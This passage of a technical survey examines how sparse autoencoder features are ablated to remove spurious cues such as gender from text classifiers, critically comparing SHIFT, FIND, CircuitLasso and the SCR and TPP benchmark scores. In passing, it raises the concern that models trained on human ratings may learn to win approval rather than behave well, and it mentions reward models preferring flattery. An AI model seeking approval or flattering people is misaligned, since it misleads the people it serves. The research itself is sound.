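The judge often gave a 0 to features that did relate to the concept. The procedure ablates high-ranking features that the judge considers unrelated to the intended task, so a mistaken 0 for a high-ranking nursing feature would remove information the classifier needs. The researchers therefore counted any score of 1 or more as related. This protects features that belong to the task, but it can also spare a gender feature that is only distantly related to nursing.

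To improve the prompt, the researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and looked at where the judge disagreed. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50%, these values correspond to 72% and 79% agreement. Karvonen and colleagues consider anything above 0.4 reasonable, but a judge at this level will misjudge a fair number of features. The values may also be optimistic if they come from the same examples the researchers used to revise the prompt.

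### Features that mix cue and task

Some features combine the spurious cue with information relevant to the task. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) met this problem in *FIND*, before SAEs were used on language models. They trained small convolutional networks to classify text, each with 30 features in its last hidden layer, and drew a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers chose the class each cloud suggested, or neither. If the majority's choice differed from the class the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature and retrained the last layer on the same data.

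This worked well in some cases. One network had learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly from the names of people who posted. The crowdworkers' votes disabled about 14 of its 30 features. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the classes, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere.

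The results for gender were more mixed. The researchers trained networks to distinguish surgeons from nurses and abusive from non-abusive text. To measure bias, they took the difference between the error rate on texts that mention men and the overall error rate, did the same for texts that mention women, and added the two differences. The table shows this sum for false positives and false negatives, where 0 means no difference.

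| Task | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | None | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| | By crowd vote | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | All with gender words | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | None | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | By crowd vote | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| | All with gender words | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For surgeons and nurses, the crowd vote reduced the bias but kept features for phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". The crowdworkers were told not to treat gender words as evidence for a class, but these phrases also name the occupation, so most workers chose the matching class.

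In the abuse task, the crowd vote increased the bias. Many of the remaining features detected phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The retrained last layer may have relied more on these features once 12 others were removed. So removing some irrelevant features can strengthen a shortcut if the judges leave mixed features like these in place.

The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases contained gender words, even if they also indicated the right class. This reduced the bias in both tasks. It barely lowered performance in the task of distinguishing surgeons from nurses, but in the abuse task it disabled 18 of the 30 features and lowered macro F1 by 4 points.

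Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues concluded that their method would work better with representations that separate such patterns, which is what SAEs are meant to provide. A dictionary with thousands of features has more room for separate "she" and "surgery" features than a layer with 30, although SAE training doesn't guarantee the separation.

### Penalising the rejected features

A language model can instead judge every feature in the dictionary, without ranking them first. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for an SAE with 65,536 features in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*. Their classifier is a logistic regression on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, at the last token of each text.

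They first trained the SAE on about 711,000 user queries, then continued training it on each task's texts. In this second stage, they trained features that were inactive on those texts to reconstruct what the active ones missed. For toxic query detection, this lowered the number of inactive features from 29,498 to 12,185 and roughly halved the reconstruction error. The second stage also makes the dictionary more likely to contain cues specific to the dataset.

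GPT-4o-mini then summarised the ten text spans that activated each feature most strongly. It used a human-written rubric to rate the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". The researchers rejected features with a clear meaning but low relevance. The paper's main text sets the cutoff at "Yes", but its appendix sets it at "Probably", so it is unclear how strict the filter was.

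For toxicity, the judge sensibly accepted a feature for requests to find someone's home and rejected one for the word "According". For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, it accepted a feature active on a Japanese mayonnaise brand and video game titles. The researchers defend this choice by saying the feature reflects attention to diverse cultures, but it could just as well be spurious.

Wu and colleagues subtract the rejected features from the activation vector x and also penalise the classifier for using their directions:

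x₊ = x − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) wⱼ

loss = −log C(y|x₊) + β Σⱼ |θ · wⱼ|

The sums run over the rejected features. Here wⱼ is the direction of feature j, θ is the classifier's weight vector, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to counter traces of the cue that remain in other features after the subtraction.

A more direct remedy would penalise the covariance between the rejected features and the predictions, but this requires a good estimate of each feature's average activation. For a feature active in 1% of texts, Wu and colleagues calculate that estimating this average to within a tenth of a standard deviation, at 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.1)² / 0.01 = 38,416 texts, and few classification datasets are that large.

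The penalty on θ needs no such estimate, and it also acts on features the judge missed if they resemble rejected ones. Suppose a missed feature has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a rejected one. If the penalty reduces θ · w to zero for the rejected feature, the classifier's weight on the missed one can be at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the length of θ. The penalty limits the weight on useful features in the same way if they point in a similar direction.

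The researchers tested the method on detecting toxic queries, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and diagnosing pneumonia or upper respiratory infection from conversations with doctors. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Method | Toxic queries | Better answer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best other regularisation method | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
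| Subtraction only | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Subtraction and penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

Subtraction alone did not clearly improve on ordinary training. Wu and colleagues subtract the features before they train the classifier, which can then learn to use whatever traces of the cue remain. Marks and colleagues instead ablate features in a classifier they have already trained, so this result does not show that ablation fails in general.

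The improvement is most convincing for toxic queries, where the training and test data also come from different sources. In the diagnosis task, the standard deviation between runs was 6.1 points, twice the lead over the best alternative. None of the three tests includes labels for a spurious cue or reports worst-group accuracy, so the gains may come partly from stronger regularisation in general. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features would help test this, but Wu and colleagues do not include that comparison.

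## Removing gender features from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that ablates features a person considers irrelevant to the task. They wanted a repair that works without examples in which the spurious cue and the label disagree. Most earlier methods need such examples, and for some tasks nobody can supply them, for instance because all the data for one class come from a single source. The researchers also raise a concern about language models trained on human ratings. If the responses that raters approve of are always the good ones, nobody can tell from the ratings whether a model has learned to behave well or to win approval.

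In a small version of this problem, the training set is biased because it contains only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The goal is to train a classifier on this set that still predicts profession correctly on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses.

### Choosing the features

The classifier is a logistic regression probe on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. For each biography, the researchers averaged the activation vectors from the end of the penultimate layer over all tokens, then trained the probe on these averages in one pass through the biased set. They tuned the training settings to make the original classifier and the oracle as accurate as possible, not to improve SHIFT's results.

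Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) and for three places in every layer. Sixteen of these SAEs sit at or before the point where the probe reads the activations. Each has 32,768 features, so about 524,000 features could affect the classifier, but only 67 had an average indirect effect above the threshold of 0.1. The researchers call these 67 features and the links between them the classifier's circuit.

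Many of the 67 features detect gendered pronouns or names. The researchers rejected one feature that responds to words about women in women's biographies and makes the words "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse) and another that responds to passages about science and academia. In total, they rejected 55 features and kept 12.

Crowdworkers gave the 30 features with the largest effects on this task an average interpretability rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen features and 36.0 for the 30 neurons with the largest effects. These crowdworkers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

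Marks and colleagues then set the 55 rejected features to zero and tested the classifier on the balanced set. In a second version, they also retrained the probe on the biased set with those features still set to zero, to recover accuracy lost by removing them.

### Results on the balanced set

The researchers compared SHIFT with an oracle and three other methods. Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) gives the probe only 20 numbers, each measuring how similar a biography is to a keyword such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" or "dissertation". The similarity is the cosine between the biography's average activation vector and the keyword's vector. This gives the probe less opportunity to use gender, but the numbers can still contain gender information if, for example, the vector for "nurse" partly points in a female direction.

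The researchers call the other two skylines because these two use information that SHIFT does not. The feature skyline ablates the 55 features in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. The neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons, setting each to its average.

The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. The last column is calculated from the other figures. Let P be the profession accuracy and G the gender match, both in percent. Male nurses and female professors make up half of the balanced set, and the accuracy on them is P − G + 50. The accuracy on the other half is P + G − 50.

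| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| CBP | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
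| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier was right for 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses, so it mostly followed gender. Ablating the 55 features raised accuracy to 84.5% for the female professors and male nurses and lowered it to 92.5% for the male professors and female nurses. Some loss in the latter group is to be expected, because gender had been a correct cue to their profession.

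After retraining, the gender match fell slightly further, to 52.0%, and accuracy improved on both halves. Retraining could have brought the shortcut back, since gender still predicts every label in the biased set. Wu and colleagues had less success when they subtracted rejected features before training a classifier. One difference is that they changed only the vector their classifier reads, while SHIFT also removes features from earlier layers, which leaves less gender information for later layers to use.

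After retraining, SHIFT matches the average profession accuracy of the oracle, which is trained on a balanced set, but its worst-group accuracy is still 2.9 percentage points lower. Marks and colleagues claim on their project page that SHIFT performs as well as this baseline, which is true only of average accuracy.

The neuron skyline shows why Marks and colleagues needed SAE features. Even when they used gender labels to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, the classifier's accuracy on male nurses and female professors was about 52%. One neuron they could not interpret was active on capitalized words and on many other tokens with no common theme.

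The feature skyline matches SHIFT in profession accuracy, so judging features by hand worked about as well here as choosing them with gender labels. SHIFT's lead in worst-group accuracy is less reliable. If male nurses and female professors average 84.2%, neither group can be below 68.4%, because the other can't exceed 100%. But the table gives a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. The researchers may have measured the separate groups on a different sample.

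### How much of the cue is single words

Karvonen and colleagues later turned SHIFT into an automated score for comparing SAEs, which makes it more important to know what this task measures. Other researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and argued that the task is too easy.

Their objection starts from the embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. "She" has the same embedding in every biography because no layer has combined it with its surroundings, so an SAE feature for the embeddings can only detect particular tokens. Ten of the 55 rejected features are of this kind, and the critics ablated them separately from the other 45. They also tried a method without an SAE, in which they deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a new probe on the biased set using activations from layer 1, near the start of the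 model.

| Change | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Ablate the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablate all 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate all 55 and retrain | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Delete gendered words, train on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Without retraining, ablating only the ten embedding features gives 93% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that ablating all 55 features gives. Ablating only the other 45 gives 66%, so the effects of the two sets overlap heavily. This overlap is expected because later layers compute their gender features partly from the embeddings, so ablating "she" in the embeddings also weakens the later features that depend on it.

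Deleting words works well here partly because the probe averages over all tokens. A probe trained directly on averaged embeddings is just a weighted word count. If w is its weight vector, e(t) the embedding of token t, n(t) the number of times t occurs and T the length of the text, its score (leaving out the constant) is

w · (1/T) Σ n(t) e(t) = (1/T) Σ n(t) (w · e(t))

Each token adds a fixed amount to the score wherever it appears. Suppose "nurse" adds 6, "he" subtracts 5, all other words add nothing, and the probe predicts "nurse" when the average over all tokens is positive. A male nurse's biography of 100 tokens with three uses of "nurse" and four of "he" scores (18 − 20)/100 = −0.02, so the probe predicts "professor". Without the four pronouns, the score is 18/96 = 0.19, and the probe correctly predicts "nurse".

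The critics trained such a probe on the embeddings of another language model, because Pythia's worked less well. After they deleted the gendered words, the probe reached 92.7% on the balanced set. The oracle, trained on balanced data with the words left in, reached 89%. This was a single run, so the probe's lead over the oracle may be luck, but the result shows that the task can be solved with little more than a list of words to delete.

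This is compatible with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that gender gaps remained after a similar deletion for 28 occupations. Biographies of professors and nurses use such different vocabularies that a classifier has plenty of other evidence without the pronouns. Among 28 occupations, some are probably harder to tell apart, so the remaining traces of gender have more influence. Measuring the gap within each occupation can also reveal biases too small to show up in average accuracy.

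The critics think the professor and nurse task is a poor test of SHIFT because a method that removes only words can pass it, but they do not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. They note that later studies got promising results on more complex data, though still in fairly artificial settings. They would like to see SHIFT improve a probe for deception, where a list of words would not be enough, or remove a reward model's preference for flattery over correct answers. They also want it to beat simpler methods, such as deleting tokens, by enough to justify training SAEs.

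The comparison with word deletion also depends on the layer. When the critics trained their probe on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. They give no SHIFT result for layer 1, so it is unclear which method would do better there.

The experiment does not show whether SHIFT can find a cue that nobody expects. Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that does not need this knowledge, and a person who read through the 67 features would soon have noticed the pronouns. But the researchers had built the biased set around gender, so they knew what to look for. A stricter test would give the features to someone who had not been told about the cue. If that person found it and it consisted of a few words, deleting those words might be the simplest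 repair.

### SAEs trained for the subject

A general SAE may lack features for a cue that is rare in ordinary text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to fill such gaps by specialising SAEs for a subject. They used a retrieval model to search the Pile for passages similar to five of the biographies, measuring similarity by the cosine between text vectors. They then continued training all the SAEs for Pythia-70M on 8 million tokens of these passages. The original SAEs had been trained on about 2 billion tokens of general text, so the extra training took little compute by comparison.

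They also tested dictionaries that were plainly too small by keeping only the first 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 features. They then specialised a copy of each reduced SAE with the same passages.

| SAE | Probe retrained | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised | No | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General | Yes | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
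| Specialised | Yes | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| General, reduced | No | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Specialised, reduced | No | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| General, reduced | Yes | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, reduced | Yes | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |

The paper's main result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points in worst-group accuracy, from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the gain shrinks to half a point once the probe is retrained. The 88.5% is also too high for a balanced set. By the same arithmetic as before, male nurses and female professors average 86.8% with the specialised SAE, so the worst group in such a set cannot be above 86.8%, and the gain is at most 10.8 points.

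Muhamed and colleagues ranked the features by their contribution to predicting gender on the balanced set, tried ablating between 1 and 200, and picked the number that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. SHIFT is supposed to work without the labels this requires. The figures for the general SAE exactly match those that Marks and colleagues obtained by choosing features by hand. If the figures come from that earlier experiment, part of the gain may be due to the different way of choosing features.

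The reduced dictionaries give the clearer result. With the general version, the classifier still matched gender for 68% of the biographies after ablation. Retraining did not help, because the dictionary lacked some of the features needed to remove gender information from the activations. Specialising the reduced SAEs fixed most of this problem. Cutting a dictionary to an arbitrary eighth is an extreme case, but a full-sized SAE could fail in the same way if the cue is rare enough. Low accuracy after ablation would then suggest that the dictionary lacks the necessary features, but measuring that accuracy takes a balanced dataset, which would not be available with real data.

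The full specialised SAEs activated 908 features on this task, compared with 602 for the general ones, and the extra features accounted for effects that the general SAEs had left in the error term. Results on other tasks will depend on the seed texts, because the retrieval model can only find passages that resemble them. A cue absent from the five biographies might still have no feature.

### Larger models and a faster ranking

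In the 2025 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B and used Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs. Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the embeddings, so for this model the method has to rely on features inside the layers, although some of these may also respond to single words.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give results for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B and on the larger Gemma-2-9B. They compare it with their own method, CircuitLasso, which replaces the ranking by indirect effects with a regression. In the version for this task, it predicts the label y from the SAE features z at a single layer by minimising

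loss(y, A · z) + λ Σ |Aᵢ|

The second term penalises every weight, so most become zero. A person inspects the features with the largest remaining weights and sets those related to gender to zero. The method is faster because it runs each text through the language model only once and needs no gradients of the model. The times below are in seconds and exclude retraining the probe.

| Model | SHIFT, time | CircuitLasso, time | SHIFT, features | CircuitLasso, features |
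|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257.6 | 36.5 | 49 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371.2 | 47.2 | 65 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908.4 | 107.4 | 71 | 59 |

CircuitLasso ranks features about 7 to 8.5 times faster, but these times exclude human inspection. At one minute per feature, inspecting the 71 features for Gemma-2-9B would take over an hour. The faster ranking saves 13 minutes, and the shorter list saves another 12.

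A sparse regression can also drop features that matter. If two gender features always have the same activation, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, and the penalty is the same however positive weight is divided between them. The regression may then give all the weight to one of them. A person who sees only that feature would leave the other in place, and the retrained classifier could use it. The results below show no sign that this happened on a large scale.

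On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso reached 90.5% profession accuracy and 75.8% in the worst group. After retraining, these rose to 94.2% and 88.7%. All four figures are close to SHIFT's. The table shows results for the Gemma models, in percent.

| Method | 2B, profession | 2B, gender | 2B, worst group | 9B, profession | 9B, gender | 9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
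| CBP | 90.1 | 50.2 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| Probe on a few SAE features | 90.5 | 51.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 50.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

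Yin and colleagues do not claim better accuracy as a contribution. The differences between the two retrained methods are small enough to come from variation between training runs, and so are the margins by which a retrained classifier sometimes beats the oracle.

Retraining accounted for more of SHIFT's improvement in profession accuracy on Gemma-2-2B than on the smaller Pythia-70M. Ablation alone provided 26.6 of the 31.2 points gained on Pythia-70M, but only 3.2 of the 24.6 gained on Gemma-2-2B. Ablation removed the Gemma-2-2B classifier's preference for gender, but before retraining it still misclassified more than a quarter of the biographies.

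The figures for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B suggest why. If the gender column means the same as in the Pythia experiment, the classifier was right for 43.7% of either the male nurses or the female professors, and for almost 99% of the other group. It therefore predicted one profession far too often, regardless of gender. This can happen when the ablated features are more active, or carry more weight, for one class. Setting them to zero moves all the scores in one direction, but the threshold doesn't change. Retraining fits a new threshold, and replacing the features with their averages instead of zero might have avoided part of the shift.

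SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods also shrinks as the models grow. With retraining, it beats CBP in profession accuracy by 9.8 points on Pythia-70M, 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, CBP does slightly better in the worst group. CBP needs no SAE, only 20 words from a person describing the two professions. Like SHIFT, it does not require anyone to know in advance that gender is the cue.

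## How much of a cue ablation removes, and what remains

Karvonen and colleagues measure a repair by how much of the lost accuracy it recovers. Their spurious correlation removal (SCR) score makes repairs comparable across tasks and models:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the oracle's accuracy. A score of 0 means that ablation did not change accuracy, and 1 means that the ablated classifier matched the oracle. The score is negative if ablation lowered accuracy. On Pythia-70M, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

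The score uses average accuracy, so it can overstate performance on the weakest group. Putting SHIFT's worst-group accuracies into the same formula gives (76.0 − 24.4) / (91.9 − 24.4) = 0.76.

The SCR score can be low even when little of the cue remains. In Yin and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the classifier hardly followed gender after ablation, but the score is only (72.8 − 69.6) / (95.1 − 69.6) = 0.13 because the classifier predicted one profession far too often. Retraining the classifier fixed this, but the standard SCR test does not include retraining.

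### Scores across tasks, models and types of SAE

The table shows the best result Karvonen and colleagues obtained with any of their SAEs in 2024. For Gemma-2-2B they reversed the roles, so gender is the intended property and profession is the cue.

| Model | Professions | Intended property, before | After | Match with cue, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | 72% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
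| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | 63% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | 64% | 83% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | 69% | 94% | 80% | 55% |

Ablation removed nearly all reliance on the cue in three of the four cases. The exception was professors and nurses on Gemma-2-2B, where the probe still matched the cue 65% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, its accuracy was 98% for people whose gender and profession agreed and 68% for the others.

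The researchers also used Amazon customer reviews, where the label is the product category, such as books or CDs, and the cue is whether the review is positive or negative. The types of SAE differed in similar ways to how they differed on the biographies. The researchers left out Pythia-70M because its probes were poor at recognising product categories, and they selected pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both the label and the cue. The tests therefore do not cover cues so strong that the probe learns nothing else.

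SAE types differ in how they keep activations sparse. The standard SAE penalises every unit of activation. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher than standard ones, and both did best with 20 to 100 active features per token. On Pythia-70M, ablating features from a single TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, while ablating features from 16 standard SAEs raised it to 88%.

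*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, using a separate probe for the cue to choose the 20 features to ablate. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best. These SAEs must reconstruct the activations from a small part of the dictionary alone, then from larger and larger parts, which encourages them to keep features for broad concepts. They reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs, so reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how well an SAE will remove a cue. They did not lead on the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less well.

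For most SAE types, SCR scores fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The fall persisted for most types when the researchers varied the number of ablated features from 5 to 500, so it can't be fully explained by 20 features being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size, and in one analysis standard SAEs also improved, though from a low level.

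*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran the test on four published SAEs. The table gives the SCR score, averaged over five runs, for each number of ablated features.

| Features ablated | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | GPT-2 small, 32,000 features | Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
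| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Each of these SAEs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. SHIFT reached 0.86 in an easier setting, where single words carried much of the cue and the researchers could ablate features in the embeddings and several layers.

Results can differ greatly even for the same layer of the same model. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated 20 features of a standard SAE at layer 4 of Pythia-70M and scored 0.04 for professors and nurses. The TopK SAE that reached 90% accuracy was at the same layer, and with an oracle at 93% its score would be (90 − 59) / (93 − 59) = 0.91. The 90% is the best of several results and the SAEs were trained differently, but the gap is large enough that one poor score does not show that ablation cannot work for a model. On Pythia-160M,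 Gadgil and colleagues' single SAE scored between 0.32 and 0.63 on four pairs of professions. On Gemma-2-2B, some scores were negative.

### Measuring damage to other classes

SCR needs examples with labels for both the cue and the intended property. Karvonen and colleagues therefore introduced a second score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), that works for any dataset with several classes. It uses one probe per class. The researchers ablate the features that contribute most to the probe for class i and measure how far the accuracy of every probe j drops. If D_ij is that drop, then

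TPP = (mean of D_ij for i = j) − (mean of D_ij for i ≠ j)

Suppose ablating the features for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and lowers the accuracy of the probes for other professions by 2 points on average. The score for this class is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23, and the TPP score is the average over all classes. A high score requires features that capture most of one concept and little of the others.

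In Chanin's runs on the smaller Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the TPP score was 0.04 after ablating ten features, 0.14 after 50 and 0.40 after 500. Removing the ten most important features for a class therefore lowered the accuracy of its probe by only about 4 percentage points more than it lowered the accuracy of the other probes. Information about a profession or a product category is apparently spread over far more than ten features.

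### How far to trust the scores

Chanin mainly wanted to test whether SCR and TPP can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Rerunning SCR on the same SAE with ten ablated features gave a standard deviation of 0.008. The scores of two SAEs tested once each must therefore differ by about 0.03 before the difference can be distinguished from noise, or by almost 0.09 with 500 ablated features.

A more serious problem appeared on synthetic data, where the correct features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider benchmarks on real language models too noisy to separate types of SAE, so in *SynthSAEBench* they generate activation vectors by adding known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such vectors and built one perfect SAE from the true directions. With ten ablated features, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. The rank correlation between SCR and how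 closely an SAE matched the true directions was 0.65 with ten ablated features but −0.64 with 500.

The number of ablated features may explain the negative correlation. If an SAE captures the cue in a few features, most of the 500 ablated features belong to other concepts, and removing them can only do harm. A worse SAE that spreads the cue over many features may benefit from the extra ablations.

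SCR did pass another of Chanin's tests. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma-2-2B SAE among its features and left their activations unchanged, the SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero. Removing the cue therefore depends on the directions the SAE learned.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs, although *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses both. The criticism matters less to someone repairing a classifier, because SCR still measures how much accuracy an ablation recovered, even if a higher score does not prove that the SAE represents concepts better.

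### Why part of the cue survives

Ablation misses part of a cue if several features carry it and only some are ablated. As an SAE's dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. A small SAE might have one feature for women, while a larger one has separate features for "she", for women's first names and for words such as "née". Ablating only the strongest of these features leaves the others in place.

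Feature absorption is a split that is harder to notice. It can occur when one concept implies another, as "actress" implies "female". Suppose the word "actress" adds a female component and an acting component to the activation vector, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. With a separate feature for each component, the activations sum to 2, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the components gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "actress" feature that contains the female component and a "female" feature that is inactive on "actress". Ablating the "female" feature then leaves the female component in the vector for "actress".

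Karvonen and colleagues describe how arbitrary the gaps in a feature's coverage can be. A feature for words that start with "S" might be active on 95% of them but miss the other 5% because other features have absorbed the information. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations would not notice the gap.

Redundant features can limit how much of a cue ablation removes, as one of Gadgil and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained eight SAEs that differed only in their initial weights and averaged the reconstructions, which is equivalent to using one SAE with all eight dictionaries. Each SAE probably has its own versions of the main gender features, but ablating 20 features in total removes an average of only 2.5 per SAE. For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, the SCR score fell from 0.039 with one SAE to 0.021 with eight. On Pythia-160M it rose from 0.63 to 0.70, so redundancy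 is not always the main obstacle.

The SAE's error term can also contain part of the cue. SCR tests compute this error before the ablation and add it back afterwards, so that only the chosen features change. Any part of the cue in the error therefore remains, however many features the researcher ablates.

The sparsity penalty itself can put the cue there. Suppose a cue adds a component of length s exactly along a feature's direction. A standard SAE then chooses the activation f that minimises

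(s − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = s − λ/2 when s > λ/2. Ablating the feature removes s − λ/2 and leaves λ/2 in the error term, but only for inputs that contain the cue. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, which may be one reason they scored higher than standard SAEs.

Adding features that capture the reconstruction error should then remove more of the cue. Gadgil and colleagues added such features by boosting. They trained eight SAEs in sequence, each on the part of the activations that the previous ones did not reconstruct. The table compares the eight SAEs' combined SCR scores for professors and nurses with those of a single SAE that has the same total number of features.

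| Model | One SAE | One SAE, eight times as large | Eight boosted SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Boosting did better than a larger dictionary in both models, as expected if the original error contained part of the cue. The evidence is not strong, because the gain on Pythia-70M is tiny, and on Pythia-160M the confidence intervals for one SAE and for boosting overlap slightly.

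Finally, a feature may represent the right concept but point in a slightly different direction from the cue. Let c be the cue's contribution to the activation vector, with length 1, and let w be the feature's direction, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. Removing the projection of c onto w leaves c − 0.9w, whose length is

√(1 − 0.9²) = √0.19 = 0.44

So about 44% of the cue's magnitude remains. Even a cosine of 0.99 leaves 14%.

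Ablation can leave more of the cue than subtracting its exact projection would, because it subtracts the activation that the SAE computed, which need not equal the projection. If the cue has length 1 and its projection is 0.9, an activation of f leaves a length of √(1 − 1.8f + f²). This is smallest at f = 0.9, where about 44% remains, and an activation of 0.6 would leave 53%.

A new classifier could still use what remains of the cue. Suppose that biographies of men and women lie on average two standard deviations on either side of a threshold, so that a linear classifier identifies gender correctly 97.7% of the time. If ablation leaves 44% of that distance and does not change the noise, the averages are 0.87 standard deviations from the threshold, and a retrained classifier would still be right 81% of the time.

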